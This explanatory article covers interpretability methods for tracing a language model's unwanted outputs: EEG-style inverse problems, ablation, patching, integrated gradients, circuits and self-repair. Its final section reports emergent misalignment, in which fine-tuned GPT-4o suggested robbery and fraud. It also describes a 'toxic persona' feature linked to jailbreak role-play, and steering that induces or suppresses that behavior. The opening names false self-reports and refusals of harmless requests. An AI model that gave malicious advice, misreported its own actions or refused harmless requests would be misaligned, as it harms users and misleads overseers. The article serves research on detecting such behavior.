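# Tracing a language model's unwanted outputs back to their internal sources

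## Inverse problems and the search for a behavior's source

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it generates a completion, which is sometimes one its developers did not want, such as working instructions for a weapon, a false account of what the model has just done, or a refusal of a harmless request. The model's weights are numbers set by training rather than by hand, and inspecting them, even with access to all of them, does not reveal why the model wrote a particular completion. Researchers therefore often start with the completion and work backward through the network, searching for the parts that produced it. An output-anchored analysis is any method that fixes an observed output and scores internal parts by their contribution to it.

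Mathematicians call this kind of task an inverse problem. Someone observes an effect, knows the rule that turns causes into effects, and has to infer the cause. Radiologists do this when they reconstruct the inside of a body from X-rays, as do geophysicists when they map the ground beneath them from earthquake waves. Much of the theory of inverse problems concerns how such inferences go wrong. Most of the same errors can occur with language models, though one important part of the analogy fails.

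### The parts of a language model

A model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The network is a stack of layers, with dozens in a large model. At each token's position, each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is often several thousand numbers long. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.

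Two kinds of parts write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies information from those with high weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Because a completion takes many runs, anyone tracing it has to choose which token's score to trace.

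A gradient is the rate at which one number, such as a logit, changes when another number inside the network changes slightly. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass yields them for every activation, but they describe only the effects of small changes.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a logit is nearly a sum too (the network rescales the stream at the end), and a researcher can calculate how much each head and neuron added to it directly. These amounts are not enough to identify which components caused the output, because a head in the fifth layer may add nothing to the logit directly and still determine what a head in the twentieth layer does.

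It is also unclear what should count as a part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to divide networks along the lines of their architecture and finds problems with them. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, whole layers are too coarse a unit, and some representations may stretch across layers. The paper treats reverse engineering as decomposing a network, describing what the parts do and then testing the descriptions, so a poor choice of parts undermines the later steps.

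One response is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many directions at once. Each direction is a line in the space of activations, and the directions in the dictionary are called features (some papers say "latents"). People can often read a feature as a concept, such as a place name or an apology.

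### Working back from the scalp to the brain

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Currents in the brain's cortex produce those voltages, and a surgeon planning an operation for epilepsy wants to know where the currents are. *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, a review of the field, writes the relation as

V = LJ + ε

where V holds the voltages, J the unknown currents, and ε the measurement noise together with the errors of the model. L is the lead-field matrix. Each of its columns lists the voltages that one source would cause at the electrodes if it alone were active at unit strength, and it depends on the shape of the head, the conductivity of the tissue and the positions of the electrodes. Getting from J to V is the forward problem. *Good practice for conducting and reporting MEG research*, a guide to the sister technique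 that measures magnetic fields, treats the forward problem as relatively uncontroversial. The way back is more contentious, because it requires assumptions about how the brain works.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions for a well-posed problem in 1902. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, give them in their usual form: a solution exists, it is unique, and it depends continuously on the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, as are most inverse problems of practical interest.

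The existence of a solution is usually the easiest condition to restore. Suppose two electrodes both measure the same source and nothing else, and noise makes one read 1.0 and the other 1.1. No source strength fits both readings exactly. The standard remedy is to choose the value closest to both, here 1.05.

Uniqueness is harder to establish because EEG has far fewer electrodes than possible source locations. *Fast ℓ1-Regularized EEG Source Localization Using Variable Projection* (Solomon, Renaut and Chung, 2025) notes that the cortical meshes researchers use can have on the order of 10,000 nodes. *Multi-Source Neural Activity Indices for EEG/MEG Localization* (Jurkowska, Dreszer and colleagues, 2025) stresses that even a perfectly accurate forward model leaves infinitely many combinations of sources and noise that produce the same measurements.

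A brain with three sources and two sensors is enough to show the trouble. Let the sensors measure

y1 = x1 + x3
y2 = x2 + x3

and suppose both read 1. Perhaps sources 1 and 2 are active and source 3 is silent, which gives (1, 1, 0). Or source 3 is doing everything, which gives (0, 0, 1). Both fit perfectly. So does every other member of the family (1 + t, 1 + t, −t), whatever the number t, because raising the first two sources by some amount and lowering the third by the same amount leaves both readings where they were. The null space of a matrix is the set of all such invisible changes. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1).

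Every source pattern splits in exactly one way into a part that the sensors register and a part in the null space. Suzuki, Wada and Sugiura (2026), in *CANDLE*, build an EEG method on this split. In the small example it looks like this:

(1, 1, 0) = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) + (2/3, 2/3, −2/3)
(0, 0, 1) = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) + (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3)

The two rival patterns have the same observable part and differ only in the part that no electrode reading can reveal. *CANDLE* calculates the observable part from the electrode readings, after reducing the noise, and estimates the rest with a network trained on simulated brain activity. This makes the method transparent about which part of its result is measured and which is an educated guess. On simulated brains that the network had not seen in training, the method scored 0.48 for overlap with the true active region, where 1 would be a perfect match. The next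 best method scored about 0.33.

### Choosing an answer anyway

Regularization is the general name for what people do about ill-posedness. They replace the original problem with a related one that is well-posed and whose solution, they hope, lies close to the truth. In the most common version, as Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, explain it, one looks for the u that minimizes

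‖Au − f‖² + α · R(u)

The first term measures how badly a candidate u misses the data f under the forward rule A. The second measures how implausible the candidate is under the prior assumptions expressed by R, and α sets the weight of this penalty. When the noise is Gaussian, minimizing the sum is the same as finding the most probable u given the data and a suitable prior distribution, which corresponds to the penalty.

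Two opinions are especially popular. One prefers solutions with a small norm, meaning a small sum of squares. The other prefers solutions with few active sources. Applied to the three-source brain, they disagree:

| Sources | Fits both readings | Sum of squares | Active sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | yes | 2/3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |

The smallest-norm answer is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is the observable part with nothing added. The sparsest is (0, 0, 1). If the truth is (1, 1, 0), both are wrong, but the error can't be detected from the data because all three answers fit it exactly. A third sensor that measures only source 3 would identify the correct one.

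Real EEG work shows the same tendencies. Methods based on the sum of squares are fast and widely used, but according to Solomon and colleagues they often overestimate how much of the cortex is active. Researchers introduced penalties that favor few sources to correct this, assuming that realistic brain activity is confined to a few places. These penalties help a great deal when that assumption is true, but when it is false they produce a precise-looking picture of activity in the wrong place. *Exact Spectral Uncertainty Decomposition for Linear-Gaussian Bayesian M/EEG Inverse Problems* (Huseynov and Haufe, 2026) therefore separates two reasons why a source may be missing from a reconstruction: the sensors could not detect it, or the prior had ruled it out. The zeros for sources 1 and 2 in the answer (0, 0, 1) have the second cause, since they come from the preference for sparsity and no measurement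 supports them.

A sparse autoencoder relies on the same kind of assumption. Its dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, so many different weighted sums of those directions could reproduce the same activation. The penalty on using many features selects one of these sums, but this doesn't establish whether the network itself computes with those features.

Hadamard's third condition, stability, can fail in practice even when exactly one solution exists. Take

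x1 + x2 = 2
x1 + 1.01 · x2 = 2.01

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01 · x2 = 0.01, so the solution is (1, 1), and the two sources are equally active. If the second reading is instead 2.02, a change of half a percent, the same subtraction gives x2 = 2. The solution becomes (0, 2), and only the second source is active.

Strictly speaking, this example passes Hadamard's test. Bednarski and Roith point out that a linear problem with finitely many unknowns and a unique solution is always continuous, but it can be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data grow into large errors in the answer. The condition number measures how much errors can grow. It is about 402 for these two equations, and the ideal is 1. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) concludes that a system can guarantee one solution in theory and still be ill-posed in practice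 for anyone with imperfect data.

Regularization helps here too. With a sum-of-squares penalty and α = 0.01, the answer to the original equations is about (0.995, 1.000), and after the change in the reading it is about (0.995, 1.005), so it no longer jumps. But if the true answer was (0, 2), this stable answer is badly wrong, and repeating the measurement will not correct it.

EEG researchers can occasionally check their reconstructions, because some epilepsy patients have electrodes inside the brain for medical reasons, and these show where the activity is. *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* used such recordings to test reconstructions from magnetic measurements in nine patients and found a median error of 15.6 millimeters. Suzuki and colleagues used data from 291 runs in 32 patients in which doctors had sent electrical pulses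 through implanted electrodes, so the correct location was known before the reconstruction began. These checks are valuable because they do not depend on the prior used in the reconstruction, but they are rare because they require surgery.

### Where the analogy breaks

A researcher with a language model's weights can record every activation exactly, without surgery. They can also overwrite any activation with another value, let the rest of the network run, and observe the output. The forward rule is the network's own code, so there is no need to estimate a lead-field matrix from a scan. If the three sources above were activations in a network, the researcher could read off (1, 1, 0) directly, and the null space would no longer leave their values ambiguous.

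The researcher knows the activations but not which of them were responsible for the output. A large activation may make no difference to the next token, and one that matters a great deal on one prompt may not matter at all on a paraphrase. In this inverse problem, the unknown is an explanation, and the data are the results of the researcher's tests on the network, such as how a logit changes when one attention head is removed.

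*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this view in detail. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. Correcting for the number of comparisons fixes that error. The paper argues that research on language models has a deeper problem, because the evidence researchers collect often fits more than one explanation, however carefully they process it.

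The word for this is identifiability. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the stated criteria allow only one. To make that precise, the paper asks a researcher to declare which questions count, which explanations are admissible, and how to score a wrong answer. Each admissible explanation e then has an error

L(e) = the average, over the questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

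where D is the chosen score. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error (setting aside differences that everyone agrees to ignore). Identifiability belongs to the whole arrangement of network, questions and admissible explanations, so the same network can be identifiable under one set of questions and not under another.

Hadamard's conditions have rough counterparts here. Existence fails when no admissible explanation answers the questions well, which *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* would call a misspecified model. Uniqueness fails when several incompatible explanations do equally well. Stability fails when slight changes to an input, or to the settings of the analysis, produce a very different explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several findings that this can happen.

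The paper distinguishes between the effect of replacing an activation and the claim that the behavior comes from that activation. This distinction matters in every case of tracing. Once the network, the inputs and the replacement are fixed, the effect has one correct value, but that value does not establish that the activation is the behavior's source.

### Two ways to have too many explanations

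*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-uniqueness that people tend to conflate. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit because the data or criteria are too weak to tell them apart. Methods that look for patterns without intervening are the most vulnerable to it. For example, someone who trains a small classifier to detect deception from a model's activations may find that many different classifiers score equally well on the available examples yet could disagree on new ones. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. As a remedy, the paper proposes narrowing the class of admissible explanations, such as by limiting their complexity.

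Preferring simple explanations is another form of regularization and has the same drawback. It leads to a single explanation, just as preferring few sources led to (0, 0, 1), but this is no evidence that the explanation is right. The paper acknowledges this and asks researchers to report such restrictions openly, so that readers can treat them as assumptions rather than findings.

Overdetermination is a property of the network in which several internal causes are each enough to produce the same output, so an explanation that mentions any one of them will fit. It mainly affects methods that do intervene on the network, and for these the paper recommends richer questions, typically more targeted interventions. Narrowing the class of explanations may not help, as a small example in the paper's appendix proves. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1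 if either node is 1. If the only question is which nodes suffice to reproduce the output with the others held at 0, there are three perfect answers: A alone, B alone, and both together. Requiring the smallest explanation rules out the third but leaves A and B tied. No other simplicity criterion can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions can distinguish these explanations. If the input is 0 but A is forced to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A in the same way. The explanation that includes both nodes predicts both results correctly, so requiring the smallest explanation had ruled out the correct one.

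In the three-source brain, only one of the candidate patterns of activity was real, and a better sensor would have revealed it. In the network with two copies, however, both routes carried the signal, so there was no single source to find.

If some admissible explanation is exactly right, adding questions does no harm, because the set of explanations that answer them all correctly can only shrink or stay the same. The hard part is knowing which questions to add. With two nodes, it is easy to see that forcing one of them to 1 will narrow the set. In a large network, a backup route may become active only on certain inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem.

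## A toy network with two routes: how ablation, patching and gradients assign responsibility

Researchers have a small set of standard tests for whether a part of a network was responsible for an output. They can remove the part, swap in its value from another run, or use gradients to estimate what such a change would do. Two networks small enough to calculate by hand show what these tests detect and what they miss. Each has two activations, a and b, and one output, y:

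"either": y = min(1, a + b)
"both": y = max(0, a + b − 1)

On the input of interest, a = b = 1 and both networks output 1. On a baseline input, a = b = 0 and both output 0. The "either" network needs only one of its activations to output 1, like the network with two copies in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, while the "both" network needs a and b together. The output to explain is y = 1, and its candidate sources are a and b.

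### Removing or swapping an activation

Ablation comes in three common forms. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on some other input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the usual argument for resampling, that zeros and averages can push a network into states no real input would produce.

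The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Suppose half the inputs in a dataset give a = b = 1 and the rest give a = b = 0, so each activation averages 0.5. In the "either" network, zero ablation of both activations takes y from 1 to 0. Mean ablation of both leaves y at min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, as if neither mattered. Resampling both from one random input gives y = 1 half the time and y = 0 the other half.

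In the "either" network, zero-ablating a or b alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither was responsible. In the "both" network, zero-ablating either one takes the output to 0. Each seems responsible for all of the output, and the two effects add up to 2, twice the original output.

Activation patching is a more controlled version of the same idea. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved value. If the logit for "Rome" falls and the logit for "Paris" rises, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this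 for every activation of interest. Patching traces only the differences between two inputs, so it doesn't detect parts that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that handle English or places in general.

The amount by which the output changes has a name from statistics, the indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as

IE = m(x, with z at its own value) − m(x, with z set to another value)

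where x is the input, z the activation and m a measure of the output, such as the difference between two logits.

Patching can go in two directions. The clean prompt is the one that shows the behavior, and the corrupted prompt is its altered partner. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original value was necessary for the behavior. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behavior back. In the toy networks the baseline is the corrupted input, so noising gives the same results as zero ablation. Denoising gives the opposite results, since restoring a alone from a = b = 0 returns the "either" network's output to 1 but leaves the "both" network's output at 0.

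Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a successful denoising result needs careful interpretation. An activation late in the network already contains information computed by earlier layers, so restoring it can bring back the behavior even when much of the mechanism lies upstream.

### What gradients add

Patching takes at least one run of the model for every part tested. First-order attribution avoids these separate runs by multiplying the change in each part's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The result is only an estimate, because the gradient may change as the activation moves to its new value, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the estimate can be poor.

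At a = b = 1, the output of the "either" network is flat because a + b is well above the point where the minimum caps it, so both gradients and both attributions are 0. In the "both" network, each gradient is 1. At the baseline, the gradients are 1 in the "either" network and 0 in the "both" network. A researcher who used only the gradients on the clean input would therefore repeat the mistake of single ablations, though with less computation.

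Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat spots. Rather than take the slope at one point, the method moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and averages the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the toy networks, this means raising a and b together from 0 to 1. In the "either" network, the slope is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so a and b each score 0.5. In the "both" network, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so a and b again score 0.5 each.

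| Test | "Either": a, b | "Both": a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating one alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gain from restoring one alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient at the input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient at the baseline | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, a raised first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Calculating the integral more precisely would not distinguish the two networks. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property they call completeness. They also prove that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Here the difference is 1 and a and b are interchangeable, so any method with these two properties must return 0.5 for each in both networks. The scores correctly show that both activations were involved, but they don't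 show which of the two opposite mechanisms produced the output.

The straight-line path is itself an assumption. If a rises to 1 first and b follows, a gets all the credit in the "either" network, because the output has already reached its maximum by the time b moves. In the "both" network, the same path gives all the credit to b. Each path yields a valid account of the output's sources, in the sense that the scores add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues favor the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could rise one by one also treats them alike, and it can disagree with the straight line. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the average over orders splits it equally. Sundararajan and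 colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Various proofs conclude that integrated gradients are the only method satisfying some list of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. Choosing a path selects one answer from several that fit, as the penalty did for brain scans.

### Circuits and faithfulness

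Researchers usually want a set of connected parts rather than a list of scores. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs and an edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is the smallest subgraph that behaves like the whole model on a task. To test one, they run the model on clean inputs but replace whatever travels along edges outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is then

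(M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

where each M is the model's average performance under that condition. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on corrupted inputs.

Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers often use for this work, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The score for an edge from node u to node v is

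(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs and L is a loss, such as the performance measure with its sign reversed. This is first-order attribution applied to edges, and it fails on flat spots in the same way. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined it with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the clean and corrupted inputs:

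(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m

The EAP-IG experiments use five steps (m = 5). On the toy networks, this puts a and b at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The "either" network has a nonzero slope at the first two steps, so each edge scores 0.4 in size. The "both" network has a nonzero slope at the last three, so each edge scores 0.6. This difference comes only from where the steps fall and would vanish with more steps. On six simple language tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits from actual patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

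A circuit can have high faithfulness and still omit part of the mechanism. In the "either" network, a circuit with a alone has a faithfulness of exactly 1, and so does a circuit with b alone. A popular search method, ACDC, works backward from the output and drops any edge whose corruption changes the result by less than a threshold, so it drops whichever of a and b it tests first and keeps the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore also measure what happens when they remove the circuit from the model. Removing a from the "either" network leaves the output at 1, which shows that the circuit with a alone is incomplete.

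Larger models have the same ambiguity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed between tokens that were common and rare in the training data, and also between repeated searches under the same conditions. Yet edges found only with rare tokens helped just as much with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two.

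They also found that some faithfulness scores are far too high. Keeping all of a node's outgoing edges in the circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior.

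### Mueller's two objections

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these failures follow from the idea of causation behind the tests. Ablation and patching are counterfactual tests, which count something as a cause if the effect would have been different without it. Philosophers have known for decades that this definition has trouble with overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and either would have shattered it, then neither rock counts as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it.

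Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but a layer of a neural network has thousands of neurons acting at once, many with similar effects. Mueller notes that researchers discard effects below a threshold, so they can miss a redundant cause even if it leaves a small trace because the network is continuous. The missed causes may also be systematic, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Mueller therefore doesn't accept that speed justifies missing a few causes.

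The other objection is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

The same structure is easy to build from activations. Let b copy a, and let y = 1 − a + b. With a = 1, the output is 1. Setting b to 0 makes the output 0, so y depends on b, which in turn depends on a. But setting a to 0 also sets b to 0, and y is still 1, because a's direct effect on the output and its effect through b cancel. Path patching separates the two effects by changing a's value along one connection and leaving the others alone. Setting a to 0 only on the route through b gives an output of 0, and setting it to 0 only on the direct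 route gives 2.

This is a problem when tracing an output backward, because a series of well-tested links does not establish that the first one affected the output. But requiring every part to affect the output can make a search miss earlier steps. Mueller looked at a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists, in which one feature for "the next item" appeared with nothing feeding into it. Tracing that feature's activation instead of the model's output revealed steps that the original search had missed. Detectors for single numbers fed detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

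Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown the two-rocks case in a large language model. When several parts push toward the same output, their effects often add up, and single ablations can find each of them. The cases already documented were instead what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a second takes over only if the first fails.

### Backup heads and self-repair

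The first known example came from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the output. When researchers ablated them, the model still mostly got the answer right, because other heads contributed more. Researchers had identified eight of these backup heads by 2023.

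In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar at the scale of whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. The compensation was only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda put it at about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so ablation still shows that the original layer matters but makes it look less than a third as important as it was.

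*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of ordinary text and examined the tokens where each head mattered most. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model compensated for the removal, though always imperfectly. In the indirect-object circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair to two heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. Removing the name movers weakened that prediction, so the two heads suppressed it less.

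Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how misleading the single test is in that circuit. The logit for the right name normally exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part by its activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. In the "either" network, for example, b has a gradient of 0 and an ablation effect of 0 while a is in place, just like an activation that isn't connected to the output.

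Backups may not "switch on" after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is a relationship that existed before the ablation. Full removal cannot settle this because it compares only two points, so they reduced the signal in steps. They had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict, then moved those neurons stepwise toward their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contributions of later parts changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until some threshold and then jump. Of 81 later directions that the neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights, which opposed the main signal more the stronger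 it was.

The toy network behaves this way too. In the "either" network, the contribution of b (the output lost by removing it) is 1 − a. It is 0 when a is intact, 0.5 when a is at half strength and 1 when a is gone. The value of b stays at 1 throughout, so its contribution can rise without b reacting to the ablation.

On this account, zero, mean and resampling ablation all weaken the signal by amounts that the researcher did not choose and that vary from prompt to prompt, so two studies can find different amounts of repair in the same model. The main evidence comes from one kind of judgment at a single token, but Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test in its indirect-object circuit followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This does not conflict with Gong and colleagues' measurements, which compare the two ends of that line.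 On either account, someone who removes one part and sees little change has learned little about how much it contributed.

### Recovering the missed causes, and the price

Some of these failures have simple remedies. Noising finds every part of an AND but can miss parts of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend choosing between them with this in mind, while Mueller recommends doing both. Chen and colleagues added the combination to three existing search methods. On GPT-2 small, it found more complete circuits that varied less from run to run, and it took little extra computation. The edges it classed as ORs mostly came from heads with the same function, and removing one of them made little difference. This is close to the kind of redundancy for which Mueller did not yet have an example, though in a small model. Faithfulness hardly improved, as Chen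 and colleagues acknowledge, because a circuit can be faithful without the second route.

Using several baselines helps gradients in a similar way. With a baseline where only b is on, integrated gradients assign a score of 0 to a in the "either" network and 1 in the "both" network, so a's scores in the two networks are no longer tied.

Testing both removal and restoration still isn't enough when redundancy is part of a larger mechanism. Suppose four activations, a, b, c and d, all equal 1, and the output needs (a or b) and (c or d). Removing any one activation doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring any one from a baseline of zeros. If the ORs and the AND have the form of the two toy networks, integrated gradients give each activation a score of 0.25, but these scores don't show how the activations combine. To learn that, a researcher has to change at least two at a time.

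Testing every combination is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 144 single ablations, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Its edges form some 528 million pairs. Averaging attributions over every order is also infeasible, because n parts have n! orders. By contrast, Sundararajan and colleagues needed only 20 to 300 gradient calls for the straight path.

Gong and colleagues avoid the explosion by removing a known set of parts first and then measuring how much more each remaining part matters than before. This takes only two extra runs per candidate. Removing a raises the effect of b from 0 to 1 in the "either" network and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the "both" network. Among the 141 heads other than the name movers, the method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58% for EAP-IG on the intact model. Averaging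 gradients along a path therefore did little to find the backups in practice. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's score fell to about 40%, which suggests that it was finding backups for the name movers in particular.

The method requires someone to have already found the name movers. The four-activation network has no obvious set to remove first, because no single test makes any activation stand out. For such cases, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set one part at a time but can still miss combinations that matter only together.

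## Harmful completions: OpenAI's search for the responsible features

In the toy networks, the output to explain was one number. Developers usually want to explain whole answers, and many differently worded answers can count as the same bad behavior. A much-studied example is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset that taught it to write insecure code. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance tips, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

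OpenAI's researchers have looked for the features behind harmful completions in three ways: finding those that became more active during fine-tuning, finding those that became less active, and computing an attribution score from the completions.

### Features that rose and features that fell

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token, and another model graded the answers. They kept the 40 features with the strongest effect, adjusted the steering strength for each so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and narrowed the set to ten.

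The strongest of the ten features activates on quotes from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by having it play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm.

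Steering the original model with this feature made the answers in every incorrect-advice dataset more probable. Training on those answers therefore directly rewards activating the feature, which helps explain why fine-tuning would strengthen it. If the feature represents a whole character, strengthening it would bring out the rest of that character's behavior along with the bad advice.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same procedure to the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Many of the features that could undo misalignment respond to answers, explanations or advice. The one whose activation fell most responds to instructional text and is especially active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding this "assistant persona" feature back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. But many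 of the features that restored good behavior did little to make the original model misaligned when subtracted from it. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as active drivers of the behavior and the assistant features as protection against it.

How much a feature's activation rose did not predict its effect well. The toxic persona ranked only tenth by this measure, and none of the nine features above it were among the final ten. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights and found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect. Most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, and many concerned things such as the structure of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features and picked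 about 30 per model that looked relevant, such as those for manipulation or mockery. A fifth of these induced misalignment, while features drawn at random from the same lists almost never did.

### Scoring a feature by a pair of completions

These results explain why Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, changed how features are selected. A feature whose activation changes a lot doesn't necessarily cause the behavior, so a shortlist of such features may omit the most important causes. Comparing activations also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Their method needs only one model that sometimes misbehaves. They sample several completions of the same prompt, pair a bad one with a good one, and estimate how much each feature contributed to the model producing the bad one rather than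 the good one.

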